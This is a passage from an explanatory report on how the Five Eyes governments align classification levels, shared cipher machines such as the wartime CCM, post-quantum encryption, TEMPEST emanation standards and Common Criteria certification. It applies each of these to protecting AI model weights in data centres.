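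Twenty of the 21 agencies consulted preferred the simpler system, according to the New Zealand Government's *Revision of the Classification System Policy 2022* (2022). The indicative cost was NZ$35 million over 20 years across 39 agencies, and officials expected the investment to pay for itself within six years. The government did not approve the simplification for the 2021/22 financial year. The official inquiry into the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks had endorsed most of Gwyn's recommendations but left out the one on simplification, and the government instead funded work that was on the inquiry's list. The 2023 wallchart still has all six levels.

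### Why the top levels match better

Gwyn found no classification reform that had abolished the distinction between SECRET and TOP SECRET. Even the bolder American proposals kept some form of it. In 1994 a US commission proposed a single SECRET level, but with a specially protected subset for most of the information then classified as TOP SECRET or under compartmented access. In 2012 an advisory board proposed keeping only SECRET and TOP SECRET. The government adopted neither plan.

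She explains that some secrets would expose a human source or a technical capability if they leaked, while others mainly give the government an advantage in making decisions. Both need strong protection, but losing a source can also cut off future intelligence, which was the concern behind the codeword rules. All five states collect or receive intelligence from vulnerable sources, so each has a practical use for a level above SECRET.

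Partners will not share TOP SECRET information with New Zealand unless it gives equivalent protection, so if New Zealand had only one classification level for isolated networks, it would have to treat all material on them as TOP SECRET. The United States added TOP SECRET in 1950 to align with its allies, but dropped RESTRICTED three years later while they still used it.

The lower levels have more to do with domestic law and administration. New Zealand's criteria for IN CONFIDENCE and SENSITIVE closely follow the grounds on which its Official Information Act lets agencies withhold information. American agencies had more than 100 separate policies for controlled unclassified information when an effort to standardise them began in 2010. Foreign partners have little reason to negotiate over markings that mostly protect personnel files or pending tax decisions, although an occasional diplomatic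 paper may carry them too.

CONFIDENTIAL protects national security information but differs little from SECRET in practice. New Zealand officials must decide whether a leak would cause "significant" or "serious" damage, but both answers lead to almost the same safeguards. This overlap is a reason to remove CONFIDENTIAL, but the five governments have reached that conclusion at different times, or not at all. The tables will need an entry for it until all five have removed it.

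### The same label with different protection

Papers with the same label can require different handling. New Zealand handled American papers marked FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY as RESTRICTED, but Australian papers with the same marking as SENSITIVE. The UK Government describes the controls for its own SECRET material as "largely aligned" with those for partners' SECRET material, with some differences. British holders of a partner's TOP SECRET papers must ask the partner before copying them, and access is likely to be restricted to people whose only nationality is British or that of the partner country.

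Governments also differ in how they classify collections of records. In New Zealand, a set of records can need a higher classification than any single record in it, if the combination reveals something new. Under the British rules that Gwyn describes, combining OFFICIAL records does not by itself make them SECRET, though officials should control a large collection more tightly. Two allies could therefore accept the same equivalence table and still classify the same database differently. The same problem could arise with a model that an agency trains on its own records, because the weights may combine information from all of them.

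British policy also covers material held by companies. The UK Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy 2023* (2023), a procurement note reissued in February 2025, applies the policy to any data that a supplier creates, processes or stores under a government contract. A laboratory that trained a model for a British ministry could therefore come under these rules for that work, but the contract rule would not by itself cover weights the laboratory had developed for its own business.

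Countries also use different criteria to classify information. New Zealand defines its levels by how much harm a leak would do. Since 2014, British officials have also had to consider who is likely to want the information. They should use SECRET or TOP SECRET only if the harm would be serious enough and the material needs defending against highly capable attackers, such as hostile intelligence services. Gwyn recommended the same double test for New Zealand's isolated networks. A paper could belong at different levels in the two countries if its loss would be serious but no capable attacker is likely to seek it.

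The British test thus considers both harm and the strength of the attacker, while the weight-security levels SL1 to SL5 grade only the attacker's strength. Two governments that matched SECRET to one of those levels would still have to agree on which models were dangerous enough to require it.

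## Encryption that allies could share

When two countries' classification levels do not match, an official can use the next higher level, but cipher machines have to match exactly. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States needed a common machine for their joint traffic, and they agreed on one without the United States handing over its best design.

### The Combined Cipher Machine

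The British and US navies first shared a British system, Naval Cypher No. 3, on the North Atlantic convoy routes. Clerks encoded messages as number groups from a codebook, then disguised the groups by adding other numbers to them. The system was slow, and American technicians doubted its security. William Friedman, a leading US Army cryptologist, recalls in *Background of Policy in Regard to Making SIGABA Available to the British* (NSA, 1949) that early in 1943 the US Navy obtained proof that German codebreakers were reading the cipher, and that this explained heavy convoy losses.

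Each country had a better machine for its own traffic. Britain had Typex and the United States had the ECM Mark II, which the US Army called SIGABA. Both used rotors, wired wheels that change the letter substitution as they turn. Britain could not make enough Typex machines for its own forces, and adopting Typex would have forced each American headquarters to carry two machines. The British rejected two simpler American devices and pressed for SIGABA.

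American cryptologists had good technical reasons to share their SIGABA cipher machine with Britain. They had designed it so that an enemy who captured one could not read messages without that day's settings. In April 1942, the United States let a British officer, Colonel John Tiltman, see the machine demonstrated. That September, the head of the US Navy's cryptologic organisation called the policy of withholding it unsound, but senior officers kept the policy.

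A later American draft, *Replacement of the Present Combined Cipher Machine* (NSA, 1949), fully explains the objection to sharing ciphers. An ally might one day become an enemy or be overrun by one. American messages would probably stay secure, but a state that had adopted American methods could make its own messages unreadable to the United States. According to the draft, this loss of communications intelligence was the main danger. Model weights raise a similar concern, because a government might trust an ally to guard a model and still object to what the ally could do with it.

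The compromise was the Combined Cipher Machine (CCM). The US Navy's Donald Seiler designed attachments that made SIGABA and Typex encipher in the same way. *The Combined Cipher machine* (2025) cites American records of 3,500 adaptors for SIGABA, 4,500 for Typex and 631 self-contained machines. Another American history gives higher figures for the SIGABA-based equipment.

The CCM used five rotors from a set of ten, and operators could insert each one in either direction, which gave 967,680 possible arrangements. The middle rotor moved with every letter, and notches on the rotors determined when it moved its two neighbours and when they moved the outer rotors. Both ends also needed the same rotor wiring and key list, so the adaptors alone did not create a working link.

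The machine entered limited naval service in November 1943, and all five British and American armed services were using it by April 1944.

### A cycle of 338 letters

The CCM had a serious flaw, which the historian Ralph Erskine describes in notes published by the research site Crypto Cellar. A rotor machine's period is the number of letters it enciphers before its rotors return to their starting positions. The CCM's designers intended a period of at least 4,394 letters, but tests in Dayton, Ohio, in the spring of 1943 found that some rotors produced a period of only 338.

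The machine repeated its sequence of substitutions every 338 letters, so a message of 200 five-letter groups, or 1,000 letters, went through almost three full cycles. A codebreaker could line up the parts of a long message that used the same sequence, which made the substitutions easier to work out.

The response was slow. In June 1943, an instruction limited messages on the circuit between the Dayton laboratory and the Navy's codebreakers to 100 groups, but other circuits apparently had no similar limit until early 1944. The Navy's codebreakers began a detailed study only in January 1944. They found that the daily keys on one circuit alone produced the short period on seven days between 12 February and 20 April.

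In February 1944, Hugh Alexander, who led Bletchley Park's work on the German naval Enigma machine, learned of the problem during a visit to Washington. He told Bletchley to limit its CCM messages to 70 groups, or 350 letters, which is just over one short cycle. The Allies also banned some combinations of rotors.

British signals from March 1945 confirm the figure of 338, though in the cases they describe only four of the five rotors repeated after that many letters. The British had also found positions in which all the rotors moved together, which made the cipher easier to attack. They found these faults in rotors already in use and in a set due to enter service that August, so sharing the machine gave the United States a second group of experts to check it.

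German codebreakers collected CCM traffic but made no progress against it. An American investigation found that an analyst could apparently recover the rotor wiring from one real message of 1,000 groups. An enemy who captured a machine and its rotors had a small chance of reading an occasional day's traffic. A shared standard like the CCM can spread one weakness to every partner, although in this case the partners could reduce the danger without replacing the machine.

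### Replacing a shared machine

Early in 1947, Britain asked for a replacement for the CCM because it did not think the machine would be secure enough for another war. At a meeting that January, the British representative revealed that Britain already knew SIGABA's principles and had used them in a machine for enciphering radio teleprinter messages. Britain offered a different design, the RM 26, but American experts considered it impractical, and Britain later abandoned it for engineering reasons.

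Agreement on a successor took years. In 1949, Britain proposed a full exchange of cryptographic principles or, failing that, the release of SIGABA's details. The American draft rejected the exchange but recommended releasing the details. Friedman also favoured release, noting that Britain had already received self-contained CCMs built on the SIGABA chassis. An American paper from 1950, quoted in *The Combined Cipher machine*, still opposed giving any foreign country the complete details.

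The partners meanwhile kept modifying the CCM. According to Crypto Cellar's *The Combined Cipher Machine (CCM)*, a new version that took effect on 1 October 1952 had 20 rotors to choose from and a different pattern of rotor movement. Machines on the same link had to change together, because a modified machine could not simply use the old method to communicate with an unmodified one.

NATO adopted the CCM in 1951. In a 1955 evaluation, it judged that the machine's security depended largely on operating procedures rather than a strong design. NATO began replacing the CCM with the American KL-7 in 1956 and ordered the disposal of the remaining machines in 1962, when age and a shortage of parts had made them useless.

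### Shared procedures and secret algorithms

An Anglo-American communications board approved the CCM in October 1942. Today, the Combined Communications-Electronics Board (CCEB) coordinates military communications among all five states. According to a US Joint Staff history, the CCEB's mission covers any military communications or electronics matter that a member refers to it.

The board sponsors the Allied Communications Publications, or ACPs, which the five states issue by agreement. One of them, CCEB's *ACP 121 (G), Communications Instructions, General* (2010), is unclassified. A communications procedure can specify how operators address a message, mark its urgency or ask for a repeat. Partners need to follow the same procedure, but an enemy who reads the procedure does not learn the message or the key from it.

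Deciding whether to share a secret algorithm is harder. If a state shares it, partners gain a new way to protect their own messages, and more people can leak the design. If the state refuses, they need another method that both sides can run. A published algorithm largely removes this choice, because partners can use the same public mathematics while keeping their keys secret and withholding the engineering details of a particular device.

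The CCEB also has a framework, ACP 185, for recognising partners' digital certificates. A certificate links a public key to a person or machine, so a computer in one country can check who is trying to connect from another. According to the US Department of Defense's page *Category III*, an allied certificate system must meet technical requirements, be covered by a signed cross-certification agreement and have an American sponsor that will rely on it.

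Cross-certification is a form of mutual recognition that can reduce dependence on American certificates. In 2006, the United States agreed to issue certificates to the other four states for three years while they built their own systems, according to DoD's *PKI Interoperability with FVEY Partner Nations on the NIPRNet* (2012). The certificates let partners access American military websites and communicate securely on an unclassified network. The partners had to extend the arrangement twice. In *From planning to action* (2026), Canada's Department of National Defence reports that it and its American counterpart signed a cross-certification arrangement on 19 November 2025.

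Allies that share procedures can still develop different standards. The CCEB's ACP 240 sets rules for attaching access controls to data itself, so that a document's label helps determine who can open it, but NATO was developing its own standard. Kille (2026) reports in *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards* that the CCEB aligned its rules for labels and access control with NATO's early in 2026. Participants at a joint meeting in May discussed encryption and key management, but those standards were still unfinished in June. Kille runs a company that sells software based on these standards, so he has a commercial interest in their success.

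### An encrypted link between two national networks

Suppose Canada and Australia connect two networks that carry SECRET material. Each installs an approved encryptor where its network meets the outside connection. The Canadian device encrypts the data before it leaves, and the Australian device decrypts it on arrival. Companies that run the cables between the networks can see the encrypted traffic but cannot read it.

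In one common arrangement, both countries load the same secret key into their encryption devices in advance. In another, the devices use certificates to identify each other and then agree on a new key for each session. Either way, officials must agree on which devices may connect, when keys change and who can authorise a new connection.

Staff then have to deliver the initial keys or certificates without letting anyone copy them. For decades, they often used punched tape. Neil Ziring, an NSA technical lead, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agency made some tape from layers of paper and mylar for durability, on rolls 5,000 feet long. Into the 1970s, it produced long tapes for encrypting messages directly. Staff also used tape to load keys into military devices, and the NSA made its last punched-tape key on 2 October 2019. Electronic distribution can remove the need to carry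 a physical tape, but the computers that create and send the keys need strong protection.

Each country also has to account for its equipment. A custodian typically records each encryptor's serial number and location, gets a signature when it moves and checks that it is still there. Keys need their own records. An encryptor with no key loaded is generally less sensitive than one ready for use, but a thief may still learn about its design, or tamper with it and return it.

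If a device disappears, its holder reports the loss and the partners work out which keys it contained. They stop accepting those keys and load replacements. They also consider whether an enemy recorded earlier traffic that the missing keys could decrypt.

A theft in February 1945 exposed a gap in the emergency plan for the CCM. Thieves in Colmar, France, stole a truck that contained a SIGABA and CCM rotors. The Allies suspended traffic that used the compromised rotors, but later had to use the same set again because they had no reserve. Searchers found the missing material in a river in March. Workers wired 17,840 replacement rotors between February and August.

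### American release and allied dependence

Wartime rules allowed SIGABA aboard a British ship or in a British headquarters only in the custody of an American liaison team. Friedman records at least one failure of this arrangement, which left the machine and its complete instructions available for the British to study. Physical control therefore delayed the spread of the design but did not reliably prevent it.

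The 1949 draft instead proposed requiring both governments to review and accept identical security rules for protecting and using SIGABA before any discussions that would disclose it. The two countries had already agreed in October 1948 on common rules for handling shared cipher material, after American officials questioned whether British physical protection was as strong as their own. Even then, the United States planned to keep a modified version, the CSP 2900, whose principles it would not disclose.

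Under current policy, the US government also decides whether a manufacturer can export a high-grade encryptor to an ally. Policy No. 8 of the Committee on National Security Systems, an American interagency body, covers the release of cryptographic equipment and information to foreign governments. The US military normally has to identify a need to communicate with the buyer, and sales generally go through the government's Foreign Military Sales programme. The buyer must also accept American requirements for protecting the equipment.

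A partner that buys this equipment may depend on the United States for approved software, spare parts, repairs or some of its keys. It may also have to replace working devices when the United States retires an algorithm. The arrangement could be very one-sided. A declassified American paper held by the NSA recommended assuring Britain that a suitable machine would be available in an emergency, without naming it, because the best choice might change over the following decade.

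Allies' dependence does not give the United States complete control, because they can develop their own encryptors, though no ally can create a shared link alone. Britain understood SIGABA's principles despite years of secrecy and could have built a copy. Friedman thought Britain had little reason to do so secretly, because it would still need American cooperation to use the machine for joint traffic.

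### The change to quantum-resistant encryption

Several common methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. An enemy can record encrypted traffic now and try to decrypt it once one exists. Symmetric encryption, in which both ends use the same secret key, is less vulnerable, and the AES algorithm with 256-bit keys can remain in service. Governments mainly need to replace the public-key methods that devices use to establish those secret keys and prove their identities.

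In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two main replacements. ML-KEM lets two devices establish a secret key, and ML-DSA creates digital signatures. The number after each name identifies a version. ML-KEM-768 has a public key of 1,184 bytes, and the stronger ML-KEM-1024 has one of 1,568 bytes. ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87 have public keys of 1,952 and 2,592 bytes, respectively.

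The table compares guidance that four of the governments had published by 2025. They may have revised it since.

| Country and issuing body | Algorithms and versions | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| United States, NSA | ML-KEM-1024, ML-DSA-87 and AES-256 for national security systems | New acquisitions must comply from 1 January 2027, and use becomes mandatory by the end of 2031, with exceptions |
| United Kingdom, National Cyber Security Centre | ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 for most uses | Plan by 2028, move the highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035 |
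| Canada, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, without one required version for all systems | Departmental plans by April 2026, high-priority systems by the end of 2031 and the rest by the end of 2035 |
| Australia, Australian Signals Directorate | ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 preferred, with smaller versions acceptable only until 2030 | Plan by the end of 2026, begin by the end of 2028 and finish by the end of 2030 |

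New Zealand's early guidance, in the GCSB's security manual, mainly told agencies to prepare by identifying the information and encryption at risk and planning their transition. New Zealand needs links with all four partners, so it will probably have to support the larger versions that the United States and Australia prefer, even if it allows smaller ones at home.

The governments agree more on the algorithms than on the versions and dates. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list compiled by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, records that Canada's cyber agency welcomed the new NIST standards in August 2024. The British and Australian agencies chose from the same standards. Sharing standards avoids the wartime problem of connecting two machines with different secret designs.

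Some of the apparent differences come from the scope of the guidance. The NSA's requirements cover classified American systems, while the British recommendations cover ordinary organisations as well. The British recommendations therefore do not show that Britain would use ML-KEM-768 on a SECRET link to Washington. Governments can also set stricter rules for high-grade equipment in unpublished documents.

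Systems can still work together despite the different versions. A British encryptor that supports both ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 can use the larger version with an American device. If it supports only ML-KEM-768, the American device will reject the connection. Common protocols and certificate formats also matter, because two products can implement the same algorithm but package its output differently.

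The deadlines could cause more trouble, because Australia plans to finish in 2030, five years before Britain and Canada. A British system that still uses only an older key-agreement method in 2033 would not meet Australia's published rules. The two countries could upgrade their link early, put a compatible encryptor in front of the older system or approve a temporary exception. An exception would keep the connection open, but anyone who recorded its traffic might later be able to decrypt it with a quantum computer.

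## Limits on signals that leak from equipment

An encryptor must receive a message as readable text before encrypting it. If an electrical trace of that text escapes the building, an enemy can read the message without breaking the cipher. The secrecy of what one partner sends another therefore also depends on how much the receiving equipment leaks.

### Why equipment leaks

A computer handles data by switching electric currents on and off. These changing currents produce changing electric and magnetic fields, so the machine acts as a weak radio transmitter whose emissions partly follow the pattern of the data. The signals can also travel along power cables, telephone lines and water pipes. Boak (1973), in lectures on the history of American communications security, says they can travel half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along wires. His greatest worry was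 that a cipher machine might leak its keys, because a stolen key can expose many messages.

In open air, the power a listener receives from a small source falls with the square of the distance, except very close to the source. If that rule held from one metre outwards, a listener at 20 metres would receive 1/400 of the power available at one metre, and a listener at 100 metres would receive 1/10,000. Some magnetic fields fade faster, and Boak says even strong ones disappear within about 30 feet. Walls absorb some of the radio signal, but a cable can carry it past them.

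### From an accidental discovery to a shared policy

During the Second World War, a researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratory was testing the 131-B2, which American forces used to encrypt teleprinter messages. He noticed that an oscilloscope across the room showed a spike each time the machine advanced, and found that he could read the message from the spikes. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified NSA history, the Army's Signal Corps demanded proof that this mattered outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers set up in a building 80 feet from an Army cipher centre in New York and recorded the centre's signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text.

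Bell proposed three remedies: shielding, which encloses the source in metal; filtering, which blocks unwanted signals on cables; and masking, which hides the signals in electrical noise. Bell built a modified machine with shielding and filters, but it trapped heat and was hard to maintain. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. After the war, people largely forgot the problem until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951.

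A new rule, probably from late 1953, required signals intelligence sites to control the ground for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that the signals obscured each other, or obtain a waiver. According to the NSA history, 200 feet was the largest zone most sites could reasonably maintain, and nobody had shown that interception was impractical from farther away.

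In late 1956, the US Naval Research Laboratory found a way to run the critical circuits at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120. Signals that could in theory be exploited from about half a mile away became undetectable beyond 20 feet. But communications staff feared that lower voltages would make their equipment unreliable, so the NSA made the method optional on several machines, and almost all installations operated without full suppression.

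In 1958 the US military adopted a joint policy to stop using equipment for classified work if its signals reached beyond the area a typical site controlled, which the policy set at 50 feet. A test document called NAG-1 set out how to measure the signals. Canada and Britain adopted the policy in 1959, which Boak says ensured consistent planning for systems the countries used together. His account of this step mentions neither Australia nor New Zealand. The original policy had no budget, deadline or order of priority, so adopting it did not mean that a country's equipment complied.

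The United States soon had trouble enforcing stricter rules at home. In the early 1960s, tests found that emissions from an automatic typewriter, the Flexowriter, could be read from 3,200 feet away. A new policy barred existing models from classified work overseas and allowed them in the United States only for CONFIDENTIAL material, with a 400-foot security zone. Agencies could get exceptions for shielded rooms or urgent operational needs. Most users could not afford the technical fixes. The CIA stopped using the machines, but most signals intelligence sites kept using them under waivers.

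### Equipment levels, building zones and wiring

Current standards cover equipment testing, zoning and installation, according to *TEMPEST standards and guides* (Alcaras and Gaeng, 2024). The equipment tests assign a product a level based on how much it leaks. NATO (2010) lists its requirements and evaluation procedures under the title SDIP 27. The table gives the three levels as described by Test & Measurement Tips, an engineering website.

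| NATO level | US level | Facility zone | Assumed distance to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | 0 | 1 metre, or a neighbouring room |
| B | II | 1 | 20 metres of open space, or the equivalent through walls |
| C | III | 2 | 100 metres of open space, or the equivalent through walls |

The official US definition in NIST's *TEMPEST certified equipment or system* confirms that the American levels run from the most containment at Level I to the least at Level III. It does not give distances, so those in the table come from the trade source.

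Zoning applies to the building. A surveyor can place a test transmitter in the room and measure how much of its signal reaches the nearest place an outsider could stand. A thick wall can have the same effect as many metres of open air. If the building weakens signals enough, the agency can use equipment that meets a less strict level. The Council of the EU (2019) also allows operating the system inside a shielded enclosure instead.

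A shielded enclosure is a metal room with filters on its cables. It can protect several ordinary machines at once, but it is heavy and expensive, and people dislike working in it. The NSA spent $134,000 on one for its key production equipment. The US Navy had one of similar size for its computers but, according to Boak, kept the door open most of the time.

Installation rules require installers to keep "red" circuits, which carry readable classified data, apart from "black" circuits, which carry encrypted or unclassified signals. Installers also ground the two separately and use filters or metal conduit where needed. Without that separation, a red cable can induce a copy of its signal on a black cable that leaves the building. The US government issued detailed guidance in NSTISS's *RED/BLACK INSTALLATION GUIDANCE* (1995).

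Machines that are acceptable individually can also leak when they are wired together. In the 1960s, the NSA refused to authorise COMLOGNET, an Army logistics network, for all classifications until the whole system was safe. Its designers built a prototype at Fort Monmouth, found several weaknesses and corrected them. The NSA approved a smaller encryptor, the KW-7, for use with three common teleprinters and required users to test any other arrangement first.

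### The same computer in two buildings

Suppose Canada uses one model of computer for SECRET reports in two places. The first is an embassy room that shares a wall with another tenant's office. Canadian guards cannot inspect that office, so an attacker could be within a metre or two of the computer. The embassy would need either a Level A computer, which corresponds to US Level I, or a less protected computer in a shielded enclosure. It would also have to control signals on the power and network cables, which may pass through the rest of the building.

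The second is a base in Canada where guards keep outsiders at least 150 metres away on every side. At that distance, Level C equipment, or US Level III, should be enough. Officials might accept an ordinary commercial computer if the site weakens the computer's signals sufficiently. Boak makes a similar point about missile silos, where expensive suppression of radio signals seemed unnecessary. The base would still need filters and separate wiring, because signals can also leave the site along power cables.

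Under US defence guidance reproduced by STIG Viewer, officials should consider distance as well as how much information the system processes, how sensitive that information is and who physically controls the site. A certified specialist must conduct or validate the review. Two partners could accept the same equipment levels and still choose different protection for the same room if one considers the local threat more serious.

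They also need to check who controls the surrounding land. In 1962, an American officer in Japan was inspecting the 200-foot zone required around a small cipher centre. The Americans could not keep other people out of this zone, and about 100 feet from the centre he found a concealed antenna on a hospital controlled by the Japanese government. The antenna was gone when he checked the next day.

### Certificates and secret limits

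One successful test is not enough to certify a product, because supposedly identical machines can behave differently. Boak says that five copies may radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and that a single machine may change with humidity or worn contacts. The American certification programme therefore also covered manufacturing. Archived NSA pages describe separate lists for Level I and Level II products. To have a product certified, its maker had to show that it could preserve the product's protection in production. Under the NSA's *TEMPEST Level I*, a product kept its certificate only while it met the standard and the company followed the programme's rules. The agency did not certify prototypes.

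European rules give manufacturers more responsibility. Under the Council of the EU's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2012), each country's national authority accredits companies and can gradually let them certify some of their own products. Before accrediting a company with fewer than ten prototypes, the authority should endorse the test documents for at least 70% of them. For a company with more than 20 prototypes, the recommended share is 30%, up to a maximum of ten prototypes. The authority must eventually endorse the documents for every prototype. Production units then get a shorter test of the prototype's weakest points. The EU chose to list companies partly because technology was changing too quickly to keep product lists current. NATO warns of a similar backlog in its own product catalogue.

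An EU state can extend its national accreditation of a company to the EU scheme without another evaluation, but it must share details of its national programme with the other authorities. Each national authority can still restrict its own country's systems to equipment it has approved. A foreign certificate therefore helps a company sell its products without obliging every government to use them.

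It is less clear how far the Five Eyes accept each other's emanations certificates. The United States, Britain and Canada have access to NATO's emanations levels as members. Australia and New Zealand are not members, and New Zealand has its own laboratory standard. Shared test methods would help all five compare results, even if they wanted different limits. American departments adopted such an arrangement in December 1970, when new laboratory standards set common procedures for testing equipment other than cipher machines but let each department decide how much suppression it needed.

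Outsiders can see the general method, but many of the limits are secret. Cryptome (1999), a website that publishes government documents, transcribed the 172-page American test standard TEMPEST/1-92 after its release, but the government had blacked out about half of the text. The NSA said that most related documents remained SECRET. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what the tests miss, but also for companies to design compliant products without government help.

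### A data centre with thousands of accelerators

AI companies train and run large models on accelerators, chips designed for that kind of calculation, and a data centre may contain many thousands of them. Certifying each accelerator as a separate TEMPEST product would be slow, and the company might replace the chips before certification was finished. It would be more practical to test a representative group of connected machines, then measure the signals that leave the building.

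According to Boak, the NSA periodically inspected the area around its main operations building and used mobile equipment to measure the signals there. It did not put the building inside a shielded enclosure. A data centre with a wide perimeter could protect its whole building the same way. A company that rents part of a shared data centre has a problem closer to the embassy's, since another customer may have equipment on the other side of a wall.

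Having many machines close together may mask some of their signals, but not reliably. In a test outside an American office that produced manuals, the signals from dozens of machines mostly faded by about 600 feet, but one typewriter remained readable. A data centre operator would therefore have to look for the strongest sources of leaked signals, which might be displays or network equipment rather than accelerators.

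A common standard would also have to specify which information needs the most protection. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, contains eight trillion bits. Even a perfect leak of one million bits a second would take about 93 days to reveal them. The same leak would reveal a 256-bit encryption key in a fraction of a second, and that key would be valuable to someone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights. Emanations may therefore be a greater danger to keys, and to short secrets in users' requests, than to the complete set of weights.

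*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for the highest weight-security level, combines building-wide and equipment-level protection, with radio shielding and power conditioning around whole zones and shielded racks for systems that process the protected weights. The draft relies on TEMPEST/1-92, and a laboratory would probably need government help to apply the unpublished parts of that document. An allied laboratory would need its own government or the United States to give it access to those parts.

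Power and cooling connections need attention even at a remote site. An article in Power Systems Design recommends filters where cables cross the boundary between red and black areas of a data centre, and warns that ordinary commercial filters do not work at the highest frequencies. The article promotes a filter manufacturer, but its advice about the boundary agrees with Boak's account of signals travelling along wires. Boak also mentions water pipes, which could matter for liquid-cooled accelerators if metal pipes leave the protected area.

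Civilian data-centre rules may not require any of this. APC Tech's *electromagnetic security a critical requirement for modern data centres* reports that guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sets no performance criteria for emanations. APC Tech sells shielding, so it has an interest in stricter rules. Many sites may not need to enclose every rack if they have a wide perimeter, filter their cables and test for emanations at the boundary.

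Boak thought that attackers usually had easier options, such as stealing keys or recruiting insiders, but would turn to leaked signals as those options became harder. An AI company could reasonably spend more on insider and network security first. It should still decide on wiring and shielding before construction, because the GCSB warns that cable infrastructure is very expensive and slow to refit if the threat later increases.

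## Accepting another country's product tests

The limits in emanations standards are largely secret, but anyone can read the standards for testing ordinary commercial products such as firewalls. This makes it easier for one government to accept another's results. The five states are among the 36 countries that recognise each other's certificates under the Common Criteria scheme. The United States and Canada also jointly validate the encryption inside products, and both governments accept each validation.

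### From national criteria to common ones

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense graded computer systems against its own criteria, known as the Orange Book. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands published a joint set in the early 1990s, and Canada published another. A company selling one product to all these governments might have to pay for several evaluations. The governments merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, first published in 1996, and later agreed to recognise each other's certificates.

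To get a certificate, a vendor first writes a security target, a document that describes the product's security functions and sets the boundary of the evaluation. The laboratory examines only what falls inside that boundary. Patel (2026), who has worked as an evaluator in an American laboratory, explains in *SoK* what this can leave out. For example, a vendor can state that the customer's own directory will check passwords, and the laboratory then assumes the login check works and does not test it.

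A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as a database or an operating system. It gives vendors less freedom to choose what the laboratory tests. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes the profile's purpose as consistency across products of the same type.

The seven assurance levels differ in what the laboratory must check. At EAL2, it tests the security functions and reviews basic design documents. At EAL4, it also studies the design in detail and examines source code. EAL7 requires a mathematical treatment of the design. A simple product with few security functions can therefore receive a higher level than a complex one with many.

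The laboratory is usually a private company, and the vendor chooses and pays it, so it has a reason to be lenient. A national certifier acts as a check. In Canada, the certifier's staff are government employees who approve laboratories, qualify individual evaluators, oversee their work and issue certificates, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Quality manual v4.2*. The certifier publishes the security target and a certification report, but the laboratory's detailed technical report stays private. A foreign agency that relies on the certificate usually has to trust that the certifier read the detailed report carefully.

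In a 2026 Australian evaluation, Viden Labs, a private laboratory in Canberra, tested Jellyfish CA, which issues digital certificates, against a protection profile from December 2017. The laboratory submitted its final technical report on 28 April. The national certifier then reported that the product complied with the profile, according to the record on sec-certs, a website that collects certification documents. Other members of the recognition arrangement can accept that result without repeating the tests.

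### Why general recognition fell to EAL2

Under a May 2000 arrangement, members generally recognised certificates up to EAL4. On 8 September 2014, 26 governments, including all the Five Eyes members, ratified a narrower arrangement. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, they now recognise certificates at EAL1 and EAL2, and those based on a collaborative protection profile. Governments, vendors and laboratories write these profiles together, and a profile can require checks up to EAL4.

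If a German laboratory evaluated a product at EAL4 without using a collaborative profile, Canada would treat the certificate as EAL2 for recognition purposes, following the rule in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. The arrangement does not require Canada to give credit for the laboratory's additional work.

The members wanted to make ordinary commercial products more secure without severely affecting their price or delaying their release. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement*, agreed in 2012, also called for comparable and reproducible evaluation results. A joint profile could also save vendors from certifying a product several times against slightly different national requirements.

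These aims suggest that members doubted whether an EAL4 certificate meant the same thing in every country. Laboratories have to use more judgment when they examine source code than when they run a shared list of tests. A joint profile reduces the need for judgment by specifying what to test and how. Members still recognise deeper evaluations, but only after agreeing on these details.

Agreeing on a profile can take years. The first collaborative profiles, for drive encryption, network devices and firewalls, appeared in February 2015. A working group of Swedish and German certifiers released the essential requirements for a database profile for comment in October 2016, but the profile did not appear until June 2020.

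The United States has gone further and stopped using assurance levels in its national scheme. Patel explains that products there must now conform exactly to a protection profile, so a vendor can't omit requirements or add others to the evaluation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* also give priority to evaluations that use protection profiles.

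### Three issuers and two consumers

Only three of the Five Eyes states still issue Common Criteria certificates. The other two, which the arrangement calls consuming members, only recognise certificates. The roles below come from Common Criteria's current membership list.

| Country | Present role | National arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Issues and recognises certificates | The National Information Assurance Partnership requires exact conformance to protection profiles |
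| Canada | Issues and recognises certificates | The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is the certifier |
| Australia | Issues and recognises certificates | The Australian Certification Authority, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, is the certifier |
| United Kingdom | Recognises certificates only | Stopped issuing certificates in 2019 |
| New Zealand | Recognises certificates only | Gave up its issuing role with effect from October 2021 |

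Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that running a certification scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. British developers and buyers showed little demand for certificates, and the agency thought product evaluation was becoming less relevant to overall security. It put more emphasis on good product development, system design and quick responses to threats. New Zealand had run a joint certification authority with Australia, but decided that accepting certificates without issuing them better reflected how much work it contributed.

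Britain and New Zealand save the cost of a national certifier but have to rely on the work of other countries, most of them outside the Five Eyes. The arrangement's 18 issuing members include Malaysia and Qatar, so Britain recognises certificates from governments with which it would not share signals intelligence. For ordinary products, a public standard and a common evaluation method seem to matter more than membership of the Five Eyes.

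### Where recognition stops

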